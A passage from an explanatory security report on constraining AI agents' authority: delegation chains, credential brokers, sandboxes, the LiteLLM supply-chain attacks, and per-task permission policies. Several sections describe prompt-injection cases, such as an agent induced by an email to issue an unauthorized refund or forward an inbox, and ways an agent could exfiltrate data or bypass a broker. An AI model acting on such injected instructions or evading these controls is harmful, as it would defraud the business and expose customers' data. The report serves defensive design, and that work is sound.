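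Block does not yet apply the full rule, because it still has to add limits such as where the request came from and what the particular call needs. Its short requests carry only the user's identity, without the name of the program acting for the user. Block adds that name and a consent check through token exchange, which it uses for work that outlasts the original request.

### When one agent calls another

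Suppose the refund agent asks a payments agent to pay customers. The payments agent has a limit of $500, because the accounts department uses it for larger refunds. If the payments agent checked only its own limit, the refund agent could get it to pay $450, and the payments agent would be a confused deputy.

To prevent this, each hop may only narrow the authority it received. The refund agent passes on authority for at most $60 on order 4417, so the payments agent's limit for this job is min($200, $100, $60, $500) = $60. The payments agent can use its higher limit only when the accounts department asks.

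Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, turns this into a formal model. Instead of one requester, the policy check receives a composite principal, an ordered chain that runs from Dana to whichever agent is about to act. Each link records an identifier, the permissions that party held when it delegated, the time, and how long the delegation lasts. If K₀ is Dana's set of permissions and Kₙ is that of the acting agent, the two main rules are:

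- Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ (each party's permissions lie within those of the party before it);
- K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ (effective authority is what all the sets have in common, after removing anything that has expired).

The second rule changes nothing where every set lies inside the one before, because their overlap is simply the last set, but it does affect expiry. Say Dana delegates to the refund agent for ten minutes from 12:00, and at 12:08 the refund agent delegates to the payments agent, also for ten minutes. Tallam requires only that the new duration be no longer than the old one, so the second delegation is valid, but on its own it would run until 12:18. Taking the intersection ends it at 12:10, when Dana's delegation runs out.

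Each delegating party also signs its link, so nobody can remove a link or widen a permission without breaking a signature. Tallam, who works for the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza, built the part of the design that makes decisions. It narrowed authority correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam argues for the wider guarantees but does not formally prove them, and has not yet tested the whole system on a benchmark with live agents.

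Token exchange can also record a chain, by nesting one `act` field inside another. With the payments agent as the current actor, the field would be `{"sub": "payments-agent", "act": {"sub": "refund-agent"}}`. But under the standard, the earlier actors are for information only, and the order system must not use them to decide on access. If an unapproved agent had been in the middle of the chain, the order system couldn't refuse the refund for that reason, so the authorization server would have to check for this before issuing the token.

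Tallam correctly objects that token exchange doesn't enforce narrowing. The standard leaves the decision to the server's policy, so a program may request and receive wider permissions than an agent earlier in the chain held. Exchanged tokens can represent the chain in nested `act` fields, which Tallam overlooks in objecting that they do not represent it natively.

### What existing frameworks handle

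*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, October 2025) reviews the state of these methods for the OpenID Foundation, which develops OpenID Connect. It finds that OAuth already works well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while the person is present, as in Dana's refund. In such cases there is a single login service, and one set of administrators controls the permissions.

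South found existing frameworks much weaker in other cases:

- **Work across organisations.** A financial adviser's agent may need data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency, which have no login service in common.
- **Work that continues without the person.** An agent that sets up a new employee's equipment and benefits may run for weeks, long after the original login has expired.
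- **Chains of agents.** Each hop has to narrow the authority, and the last system has to be able to verify the whole path back to the person.
- **Agents that serve a group.** OAuth assumes one user, and South found no popular protocol for an agent that several people share.
- **Agents that operate a screen.** An agent that clicks through a website under a person's login bypasses the controls on software connections.

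Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, partly solves the problem of the absent user. It lets an agent send an approval request to the person's phone and carry on with other work until an answer arrives. It doesn't reduce the number of requests, so a busy agent can still tire its user with them.

These findings are identity specialists' judgement rather than test results. WorkOS, which sells login software, supported the paper by contributing the author's time. But the specialists do not claim their own standards are sufficient, which makes the list of gaps more credible.

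### Uber's deployment

Uber has since built a system for chains of agents inside one company. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) explains that Uber built it because a change proposed by an agent did not show which person had started the work. For example, an engineer on call might ask one agent about an alert, that agent would consult a second, and a third would propose a change to the alert's settings. The proposed change would carry only the third agent's name.

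Uber uses a form of token exchange. Before each call, an agent uses a SPIRE credential to prove to a token service which workload it runs in. The service checks a registry to confirm that the agent belongs in that workload, then issues a token that works for a single destination and expires within minutes. The token lists each person and agent involved so far, such as the engineer, the on-call agent and the investigation agent. A gateway in front of Uber's tools checks the token and applies the rules for the tool being called.

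The engineers first considered a proxy that would sit between agents and handle identity for them. They instead put the exchange into the software kit that Uber's developers use to build agents, partly because a proxy alone wouldn't have enough information about what led up to a call. The drawback is that older agents don't have the new code, and Uber was still moving them over when the post appeared in May 2026.

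Mathew and colleagues say that thousands of internal agents use the system, but not what share of the total that is. They also report that 99% of token exchanges take less than 40 milliseconds. Their graph covers about four days and shows most values below 10 milliseconds, with occasional spikes to 40. Thirty exchanges in a row would therefore usually add no more than about 0.3 seconds to a task, or 1.2 seconds if every exchange hit a spike. For most agents, that is negligible compared with the time the language model takes.

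All these figures are Uber's own, and the post gives no count of blocked attacks or wrongly refused requests. The post is good evidence that a large company can carry a person's identity through several agents without slowing them much. It is weaker evidence for the intersection rule, because it explains how Uber records the chain and limits where each token works but describes no requirement that permissions shrink at every hop. Uber presents permissions that adapt to context as future work.

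### Crossing company boundaries and narrowing without a server

Uber runs every agent, tool and token service in its chain. The shop's agent, by contrast, may have to file a claim with the parcel carrier, which has its own authorization server and no reason to trust a token issued by the shop's server. *Position* (2025), a conference paper with South as corresponding author, argues that an outside party must be able to verify who delegated authority to an agent and the exact scope of that authority.

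The identity assertion grant is a proposal for companies that accept the same login service. The shop's login service would give the agent a signed statement that it is working for Dana and is requesting access to the carrier. The agent would present this statement to the carrier's authorization server, which would issue its own token under its own rules. The shop could control centrally which outside services its agents reach, but only if the carrier had agreed to trust the shop's login service. A related IETF proposal, identity chaining, carries the original identity through several organisations by exchanging tokens each time a request passes from one to the next.

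Transaction tokens are for requests that pass through many services inside one company. When Dana's request enters the shop's systems, a token service would record and sign who asked, what they asked for and the circumstances. Every internal service would then receive those signed details, so a compromised service couldn't change a $60 refund to $600 without detection.

Macaroons, introduced in 2014, are tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting a server. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. The issuer uses a secret key k to compute s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier). To limit the macaroon to one order, the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order = 4417") and passes on the new limit and s₁, but not s₀. The next holder can add "amount ≤ 60" in the same way, but can't recover s₀ to remove the earlier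 limit. The order system knows k, so it can recompute the sequence and check that the final code matches. Biscuits, a newer format, work on the same principle but use public keys, so a system can verify one without holding the secret.

| Design | Where it fits | How authority narrows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Systems with a central authorization server | The server issues a narrower token, if its policy requires that | Finished IETF standard since 2020 |
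| Transaction token | Many services inside one company | A token service fixes the details when the request enters | Not a numbered standard in April 2026 |
| Identity assertion grant | Companies that accept the same login service | The receiving company applies its own limits | IETF draft in October 2025 |
| Macaroon | Agents that delegate without a central server | The holder adds limits that nobody can remove | Published design with working software, not an IETF standard |

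Only token exchange is safe to treat as a finished standard in late 2026. South described the identity assertion grant as a draft. In the April 2026 proposal, McGuinness gives standard numbers for the other token formats but none for transaction tokens. The IETF may have moved either forward since, so a company should check their status before building on them.

For the shop, the choice between token exchange and macaroons matters more. Token exchange can name every party but leaves narrowing to the server's policy. A macaroon guarantees narrowing, but its list of limits doesn't show who added them, and it is hard to cancel. If Dana withdraws her permission, South sees no clear, immediate way to cancel tokens that agents have already narrowed and passed on. A proposal by Prakash would record names and limits in one chain that holders can only add to. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent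 AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports that Prakash's proposal took 0.049 milliseconds to verify a token and rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Dana's shop already has a central server and short chains, so token exchange suits it better.

### Where the intersection rule falls short

The rule can only compare limits that a system can express. Many systems have a single permission called something like "refunds", with no field for an amount or an order. Dana has that permission, the agent has it and the task needs it, so the intersection is "refunds", and the agent can refund up to Dana's $200 on any order. The broker can still enforce the $60 limit, because each call includes the amount, but nothing else enforces that limit if a request bypasses the broker.

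Requests for several permissions at once make this worse. Under token exchange, a program that names several scopes and several systems is asking for every combination. Suppose the refund agent needs to read customer records and write refunds. If it requests "read" and "write" for both systems together, it gets four permissions instead of two, including the power to change customer records. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this.

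An ordinary software fault can also remove one of the limits. Tallam describes such a fault, which involved no attack, on a working enterprise platform where a gateway was supposed to confine each user to a particular workspace. When the gateway failed to link the session to the workspace, it continued with the user's general login, which gave wider access. The fix was to refuse the request whenever the link failed. A similar fault at Dana's shop would drop the task's limits and fall back to $100 on any order. Under the rule, a missing set of limits has to count as empty, as a missing consent record does at Block.

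Permissions may also change during a task. Dana might ask the agent in the morning to work through 300 late-parcel refunds, then move at noon to a job in which she may not issue refunds. In Tallam's version of the rule, the chain holds the permissions Dana had when she delegated, so the agent continues until the delegation expires. Block's version checks her current permissions, so the agent stops at noon.

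Tallam uses the recorded permissions so that a person delegates only what she could legitimately give at the time, and not whatever she gains later. That doesn't justify letting the agent keep a permission she has since lost. The shop could limit the agent to permissions that Dana held in the morning and still holds now. It would then have to look up her permissions again for every refund, and a batch may stop with 140 customers paid and 160 still waiting. Cancelling Dana's original token doesn't automatically affect tokens that the server has already issued in exchange for it, so token exchange doesn't solve the problem by itself.

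Short expiry times help less with a fast agent. One that makes ten refunds a minute on a five-minute token could make another 50 after the shop withdraws permission. A token that expires after a set number of uses caps the refunds at that number, however fast the agent works. Tallam credits the analysis to Parakhin, who reports 120 times fewer unauthorized operations with this method. Limiting uses helps with any fast agent, though the size of the improvement depends on the agent's speed and the token's lifetime.

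Combined information is harder to control, because the rule checks each item separately. Suppose clerks at the shop may see the refund total for each shift and the staff rota. By comparing the two, an agent could work out how much each colleague refunds, which only managers may know. Each lookup would still be within the permissions of the clerk, the agent and the task. Tallam cites an attack that split legitimate requests into steps that were harmless individually but together broke security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. A company can ban particular combinations or track which sources went into an answer, but Tallam regards the general problem as unsolved.

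Narrowing an agent's authority can also make its answer misleading. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for the liabilities that could affect a company's valuation, and the agents leave out a memo they don't have permission to read. Denying them access is the right decision, but the analyst needs to know that the summary is incomplete.

When several people will read an agent's answer, the requester's permissions are the wrong ones to check. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, and it may post them in the channel. Extending the intersection of permissions to every member of the channel would prevent this, but in a channel of fifty people the agent could use only what all fifty may see, making it of little use to the officer.

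## Putting the broker where every request must pass

The refund agent now has an identity and a token that covers one refund. They do little to restrict it if it can bypass the broker and reach the order system directly, for example with an old API key left in a file on the same machine. Complete mediation means that no such route exists, and whether the shop can achieve it depends on where it puts the check.

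### Four places for the check

| Place | What a check there can use | What it misses | Delay and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | Dana's instruction, every tool call, local commands and file edits | Anything the agent does once someone has altered the program | Almost no delay; every agent needs the current code |
| Gateway for MCP and other tool traffic | The agent's identity, the tool, the order number and the amount | The conversation behind the call, and any call that takes another route | One extra network hop; someone has to keep up with each tool's request format |
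| Network exit | The destination, for any program on the machine | Local actions, and usually the content, because most traffic is encrypted | Little delay; someone has to maintain the list of destinations |
| The order system itself | The state of the order, whatever route the request took | The task behind the request, unless the token states it | No extra hop; the shop has to build the rule into each system separately |

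Suppose Dana asked for a refund on order 4417, but the agent is about to refund order 4471. A check inside the agent's program could catch the mistake by comparing the order number with Dana's message. A gateway receives the order number but not her message, unless the support software passes it on. A filter at the network exit detects only a normal connection to the order system. The order system can reject the refund if order 4471 doesn't qualify for one, but otherwise it will issue the money.

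So the check with the most context is also the easiest to tamper with, since it runs in the same program as the agent. Gateway makers are trying to get that context from outside the agent. Okta, which sells login software, launched a gateway for agents in September 2026. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Ric Smith, Okta's president of products and technology, thinks a vendor has to sit both in front of the model, to capture the conversation, and behind it, to capture the actions the model proposes. Okta plans to use an agent's context in access decisions from 2027. It is still researching how narrowly it can set permissions without blocking legitimate work.

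None of this helps if agents can bypass the gateway. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, Hartman (2026) draws a lesson from the brokers that companies use to control their staff's access to cloud services. Having the network block every other route works better than trusting each program to send its traffic through the broker, and a hijacked agent has every reason to try other routes. At Dana's shop, a firewall rule could ensure that agents' refunds reach the order system only through the gateway. The order system should still refuse a second refund on the same order, because the gateway would have no record of a refund Dana had made by hand.

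### Keeping the credential from the agent

Hartman's document is one specialist's proposal for the full design of a broker. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which means that Hartman submitted it to the IETF and no IETF group had taken it up. Hartman last updated it on 29 March 2026, and it was due to expire on 30 September.

The central idea is that one part of the broker makes every decision without handling credentials, and a separate part only delivers the credentials. For the $60 refund, this would work roughly as follows.

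1. The agent sends a signed request that names the agent, the order system, the refund, order 4417 and how long it needs access. It also gives a reason.
2. The decision point checks the agent's identity and compares the request with the policy and with the agent's usual behaviour. It approves the request, refuses it or passes it to a person.
3. If it approves, it sends a signed decision to the delivery point, which acts on nothing else.
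4. The delivery point fetches the shop's long-lived credential from a vault, a protected store for secrets. It uses that credential to obtain a token for this refund, then wipes the credential from its memory.
5. The agent receives the token, which works only with a key pair that the agent has just created, and calls the order system.
6. The token expires, perhaps after 60 seconds. The agent can't renew it and has to make a new request.

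The decision point does not use the agent's stated reason, which goes into the log for investigators. This is sensible because an agent that had obeyed a malicious email would justify a malicious refund as well as a legitimate one.

Hartman claims that breaking into one part does not give an attacker the other. That is true of the credentials but somewhat understates the danger. An attacker who controls the decision point can sign approvals, and with one hijacked agent to submit requests could keep collecting tokens. An attacker who controls the delivery point doesn't need approvals, because the long-lived credentials pass through it. The draft rates this as its only critical threat and acknowledges that it can't remove the exposure while the delivery point is obtaining a token. Still, the separation limits what an attacker gets from the decision point to tokens that soon expire.

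The draft describes three ways to give an agent access, and they differ in what the agent ends up holding.

| Method | What the agent holds | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Nothing that the order system would accept | Works with any service, and the broker can inspect every request | Every call takes an extra hop and fails if the proxy is down |
| Short-lived token | A token that expires within seconds or minutes | The agent calls the service directly | The service has to support such tokens |
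| Temporary handover | The real long-lived credential, until the broker revokes it | Works with any service and is simple to build | If revocation fails, the credential stays live indefinitely |

Hartman prefers short-lived tokens, which the large cloud providers already issue, and would keep handover for old systems that allow nothing else. For Dana's shop, the choice depends on what the order system can enforce. If its tokens can be limited to a $60 refund on order 4417, a short-lived token is quicker than a proxy and about as safe. If the order system has only one "refunds" permission, the shop should use the proxy, so that the broker stays in the path and enforces the limit.

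The draft's preferred method, in which agents call services directly, is also in tension with its advice to prevent bypass by blocking direct connections. A small filter beside each agent, which the draft also suggests, would satisfy both by letting a call out only if it carries a token from the broker. This puts a component back in the path of every call, but the filter is simpler than a full proxy. A later draft by Sweeney, from July 2026, instead wraps credentials so that agents never see the underlying OAuth tokens.

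### A coding agent on a laptop

The refund agent is fairly easy to confine because it has only two tools. Suppose one of the shop's developers uses a coding agent to fix a bug in the refund form. It runs on her laptop, under her account, with a terminal. It can start any program and open any file that she can, including the keys she uses to log in to the shop's servers. If it runs a command that changes one of those servers, it makes no MCP call, so a gateway for MCP traffic never receives the request.

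A sandbox is a closed environment in which the operating system limits the files and network connections that a program can use. The agent could work there on a copy of one code project, with a terminal but without the developer's keys, so its commands couldn't read them. Thakker, in his interview with Help Net Security, would make the environment disposable and keep all credentials out of it. He would also put several of the limits outside the agent's own command policy, so that they hold even if the agent gets around that policy. The firewall would control the network, the version control system would protect the main copy of the code, and the identity system would control credentials.

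Hartman and Thakker seem to disagree about where the vault can go. Hartman says that every part of the broker can run on a single laptop, with the same trust model as in a large company. Thakker says that a vault on the agent's own machine only moves the secret without protecting it. Thakker is right if the agent and the vault both run under the developer's account, because a command typed by the agent can probably read whatever the vault can. A local vault becomes useful when a sandbox keeps the agent away from the vault's files and memory, and Project Navi's three containers are meant to provide this kind of isolation. Hartman's list of remaining risks includes shared development machines without it. A vault on a separate machine is safer still, because an agent that escapes the sandbox still hasn't reached the vault.

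The sandbox also needs a list of allowed destinations. Thakker would start with no network access and add exact hosts one at a time. He finds that these lists usually fail because of package installs. Developers need packages, so the public registries, where strangers can publish, end up on the list. He recommends an internal registry that holds only packages the company has approved.

An agent can also leak data through an approved host. It could request an ordinary web page and put a customer's record in the address after the question mark, and the filter would allow the request because the host is approved. Approving a code-hosting site also means trusting whatever people can write on it. Thakker doesn't think this can be solved at the network level. He would require a person's approval before an agent that has read untrusted material sends data out or does anything consequential. A coding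 agent reads other people's code and documentation all day, so it would often have to wait for approval.

### Accounts and keys that an agent obtains while working

A vault can protect only the credentials someone has put in it, and an agent may acquire others as it works. Suppose the refund agent needs to trace a parcel, and the shop lets it sign up for a carrier's tracking service. The carrier sends back an API key that also lets its holder book deliveries at the shop's expense, although nobody approved the agent to do that.

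Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that approving an agent's purchase or sign-up should not determine what the agent may do with the resource it gets. In their example, an agent may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer for a task. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. Spending limits don't cover free resources, so an agent allowed one active worker could enrol four free ones under different names. A refund is also not enough if it leaves the credential working.

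They propose to quarantine whatever the agent acquires. The carrier's tracking key would go to the broker, which would check with the carrier what the key can do. The broker would compare the result with the task's limits and with everything else the agent already has, because a rule may allow an agent to read private data or to publish, but not both. This key would stay in quarantine because it can also be used to book deliveries, and the shop would have to get a narrower one. If a key passes, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only through the broker, and the broker checks every later use.

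In tests, the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a trial with Docker, which runs programs in containers, both legitimate cases completed and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized request to start a container. Zhu and Wang chose these cases in advance, so the results show that the software follows its rules but are weaker evidence of how it would handle an attacker who finds a new route.

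The safety proofs assume that every acquisition and every use passes through the broker, and that the provider reports fully and honestly what a credential allows. An agent that signs up through a browser may read the new key off the screen before the key is quarantined. Zhu and Wang would not activate a resource if neither the provider nor a gateway can keep its raw credential from the agent. For the shop, that probably means blocking sign-up pages and having a person open new accounts.

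### How attackers compromised LiteLLM

The main objection to a broker is that it gathers the authority of many agents in one place, so whoever breaks into it may get all of it. Even without a break-in, a broker that attaches a credential to any request an agent sends can become a confused deputy. And when the broker fails, all the agents that depend on it stop.

LiteLLM has had both break-ins and outages. Companies use this open-source software as a gateway between their own programs and AI models from many providers. It carries requests to models, while the refund broker carries requests to tools, but both hold other systems' keys.

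The March 2026 attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process. On 19 March, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers redirected version labels in a Trivy repository to a malicious release. LiteLLM had not locked Trivy to a specific version, so its build system fetched the malicious one. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the scanner shared an environment with the steps that publish new releases. The publishing credentials were stored there as permanent settings that any step, including the scanner, could read.

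At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. They left the main copy of LiteLLM's source code unchanged, so a customer who inspected it would have found no malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware searched for, including cloud credentials, server login keys and database passwords. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the malware also installed permanent backdoors and spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run containers. The attack was discovered when the package crashed inside a code editor.

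LiteLLM says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time is probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the registry and breaks the time down into stages. The download count overstates the number of victims because automated systems install the same package repeatedly. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. A link to a domain doesn't prove that the attackers got into that company.

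Customers who ran the gateway's official container image were unaffected because LiteLLM had pinned the version of each component in it. The malware mostly took credentials left on developers' laptops and build machines. Hartman cites the attack as a reason to have a credential broker, and it supports the case against scattering long-lived keys. It is weaker evidence of what happens when someone breaks into a working broker.

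A second attack, in October, comes closer to that. On 27 May LiteLLM had accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for running agents. The team flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The platform proposed code changes with a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner and carried the owner's full access. The problem was the same as with Dana's password, but far more was at stake. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to take the token, and then obtained the tokens of two engineers.

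LiteLLM had tightened its release process after March, but that week it had relaxed a rule that only an account locked to one device could approve a release. On 21 October the attacker triggered a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own systems then built, signed and published the malware, so the signature was genuine. This time some official container images were malicious too. The malware included code to read the gateway's database of stored provider credentials, and within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials.

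LiteLLM's outages had more ordinary causes. In April 2026, when a customer's database briefly stopped responding, the gateway froze for 30 to 120 seconds. Monitoring software treated the gateway as failed and shut it down, so a short database fault became a full outage. In September, one customer's gateways ran out of memory, with a single process using 61 GB, and thousands of requests failed.

### What the replies to the objection can do

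Keeping every key in one broker can reduce the number of keys the shop should expect to lose. If 20 agents run on separate machines, each holding one key, and each machine has a 2% chance of a break-in over a year, the expected loss is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 keys. If a broker holds all 20 keys, the expected loss is 20q, where q is the broker's own chance of a break-in over the year, so the loss is lower if q is below 2%. That seems achievable, since a broker doesn't read customers' email or run code that a model has just written. But a break-in at the broker would lose all 20 keys at once.

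Per-agent permissions reduce that loss and solve part of the confused deputy problem. The broker should hold a separate credential for each agent, so that a hijacked refund agent can't get the broker to use the accounts department's $500 limit. Thakker would also give the broker its own list of allowed destinations. No arrangement of credentials prevents the refund agent from misusing its own $100 limit.

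A separate host keeps a hijacked agent out of the broker's memory. It would not have protected a broker that installed the bad version in either LiteLLM attack, because the malicious code arrived inside the broker's own software. Pinning that software to fixed versions helps against such attacks, and so does waiting before installing new releases. PyPI suggests making installers ignore recent releases, and gives three days as an example. The malicious LiteLLM releases were all gone within three hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. It would also delay urgent security fixes unless the shop made an exception for those, and it relies on somebody else installing the bad version first and noticing the problem.

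In Hartman's draft, the broker issues no credentials during an outage of the decision point, the delivery point, the vault or the log. If only the approval service fails, the broker still handles low-risk requests but refuses those that need a person's approval. This is the safe choice, but it makes the broker less reliable than any of its parts. If each of the four is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the broker can issue credentials 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time, which leaves about 2.9 hours of refusals in a 30-day month. Short-lived tokens don't change this much, because agents with 60-second tokens would stop within a minute of an outage, although the draft says such tokens avoid a single point of failure.

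Dana's shop can tolerate that because she can make refunds by hand under her own login. A business without that option will be tempted to build an unofficial way around the broker, which Hartman lists as a separate threat. The draft instead offers emergency access, which two people must authorize and which ends after 30 minutes by default. The log still records everything, and a review follows. A company whose agents do urgent work could also run spare copies of the broker, but each spare is another machine with access to the vault.

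## Deciding what each agent may reach

With the broker in place, the shop has to decide which tools the refund agent may call, on which orders and for how much money.

### From "refunds: write" to a single refund

A permission can cover every operation of one type or only a single operation. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) contrasts permission to make bank transfers in general with permission to transfer $100 to Bob. The refund agent's permission can likewise cover all refunds or only one.

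| Permission | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|
| "refunds: write" | Refund any order, up to whatever the order system allows |
| Refunds of up to $100 | Refund $90 on order 4502 because an email told it to |
| Refunds of up to $60 on order 4417 | Refund the right customer too little, or more than once |
| One refund of exactly $60 on order 4417 | Only what Dana asked for |

Agent software often starts at the top of this table. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common frameworks for building agents, found that they let a developer choose which tools an agent can use but don't, by default, authorize each call. An agent with the refund tool can therefore issue any refund.

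NIST recommends looking at Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for narrower grants. It lets a program ask for permission with structured details, such as an amount and an order number, instead of a short label like "refunds".

### The refund agent's policy

In plain words, the shop's policy could be: "The refund agent may refund the order that the clerk named, up to the amount the clerk asked for. The refund may never exceed the clerk's own limit or $100. Nobody may refund an order that the shop has already refunded."

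Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon for writing access policies. In Cedar, the same policy might look like this, with amounts in cents:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.number == context.taskOrder &&
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= context.taskAmount &&
  context.amount <= context.clerkLimit &&
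  context.amount <= 10000
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when { resource.alreadyRefunded };
```

| Part of the policy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `permit` | Allow a request that meets all the conditions below; Cedar refuses anything that no `permit` rule covers |
| `principal == Agent::"refund-agent"` | The rule applies to this agent alone |
| `action == Action::"issueRefund"` | It covers refunds and no other operation |
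| `resource is Order` | The refund must be on an order |
| `resource.number == context.taskOrder` | The order must be the one Dana named |
| `context.amount > 0` | The amount must be positive, in case the order system treats a negative refund as a charge |
| `context.amount <= context.taskAmount` | The agent may not refund more than Dana asked for |
| `context.amount <= context.clerkLimit` | Nor may it refund more than Dana could herself |
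| `context.amount <= 10000` | The agent's own limit is $100 |
| `forbid` … `when { resource.alreadyRefunded }` | Refuse a second refund on the order, whoever asks; `forbid` overrides `permit` |

The owner writes this once, and it covers every refund because the broker fills in the `context` values each time. If the agent misreads the order number as 4471, the request fails at the first condition. The broker must take `taskOrder` and `taskAmount` from Dana's request, not from the agent, since a hijacked agent would report that Dana had asked for order 4502. Getting these values is easy if she picks the order on a screen. If she types "please refund the lady with the broken lamp", some component has to work out which order she means.

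When a rule refers to a missing value, Cedar reports an error and skips the rule. Skipping the `permit` rule safely leads to a refusal, but skipping the `forbid` rule removes the protection against double refunds. The broker should therefore refuse any request that produces an error.

### Finding the right limits by trial

Few owners will get the limits right on the first attempt. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MCP recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more as needed. The procedure for the refund agent could go as follows.

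1. **List the tasks.** The support team writes down what the agent is for, which tools and records each task needs, and the largest amount involved.
2. **Grant nothing by default.** The owner then adds one rule for each task on the list.
3. **Run a trial.** The agent works through old requests on a test copy of the order system. The broker logs every refusal, with the task and the condition that failed.
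4. **Widen where a real task needs it.** If the agent can't check whether a parcel arrived, the owner adds read access to delivery status. If the broker refused $90 on order 4502 because the idea came from a customer's email, the rule worked and should stay as it is.
5. **Remove what goes unused.** After a few months, the owner compares the permissions with the log. A task that comes up once a year can have a temporary permission when it is due.

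The last step is easy to neglect because skipping it causes no visible failure. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call correctly from maintaining least privilege throughout an agent's lifetime. A broker may check every call correctly while the agent keeps a permission it no longer needs.

Permissions that are too narrow are easy to spot because tasks stall, the log fills with refusals, and clerks go back to making refunds by hand. Clerks may also start lending the agent their passwords again, which is worse than the narrow permissions themselves. Permissions that are too wide produce no errors, so the owner has to look for them. For example, a refund limit of $100 is too wide if the largest refund all year was $64.

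Even large companies ship connectors with excess permissions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their advertised functions needed, and found six connectors that requested too many. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only to read email but requested permission to change and delete it too. Its permissions covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. *SkillScope* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular job, and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312, or just under 10%.

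### Command rules for a coding agent

For a coding agent with a terminal, the rules have to cover commands. Thakker, whose interview with Help Net Security includes a ten-line policy for such an agent, would list the commands it may run instead of those it may not, because it will always find one that nobody thought to forbid. His rules on commands and files come to roughly this:

| Without asking | After a person approves | Never |
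|---|---|---|
| Build, test and format the project | Run any command not on the approved list | Open files that hold keys or passwords |
| Read the project's history and edit its files | Add a new outside package | Work on files outside the project |
| Save changes to its own branch and propose them for review | Deploy, delete, or change shared systems or data | Merge its own changes or overwrite a protected branch |
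| | | Raise its own privileges or edit its own policy |

The program that runs the agent has to enforce these rules, since asking the model to follow them isn't enough. It also logs each command with the agent's identity and the task, and ends the session when the agent reaches a cap on spending or running time.

A list of approved commands works only if the agent runs inside a sandbox. An agent that may edit files and run tests can write a "test" that does almost anything, then run it with an approved command.

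### Deriving permissions from the task

Handwritten rules suit an agent with one job, but not a general assistant that may book a flight in the morning and tidy a mailbox in the afternoon. A policy that covers both tasks gives the assistant more access than it needs for either one. Several research groups have therefore tried to work out the permissions from each task as it arrives.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy and ordinary software enforces it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

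1. The model reads only the user's request and writes a first policy, which allows a search for Alice's email and nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The model proposes to add tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes to allow posts to that name only. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
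4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt. If the injection fools the model into proposing such a rule, that widens the policy and again needs approval.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether a change widens the policy. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows.

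On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The first policy, without updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from writing the rules before the agent had read anything untrustworthy. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, though some models completed marginally fewer. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

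MiniScope relies less on a model's judgement. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the smallest set of existing OAuth permissions that covers it. Each permission costs as much as the number of operations it allows, and the solver minimises the total:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), where x(v) is 1 if the set includes permission v and 0 if not,

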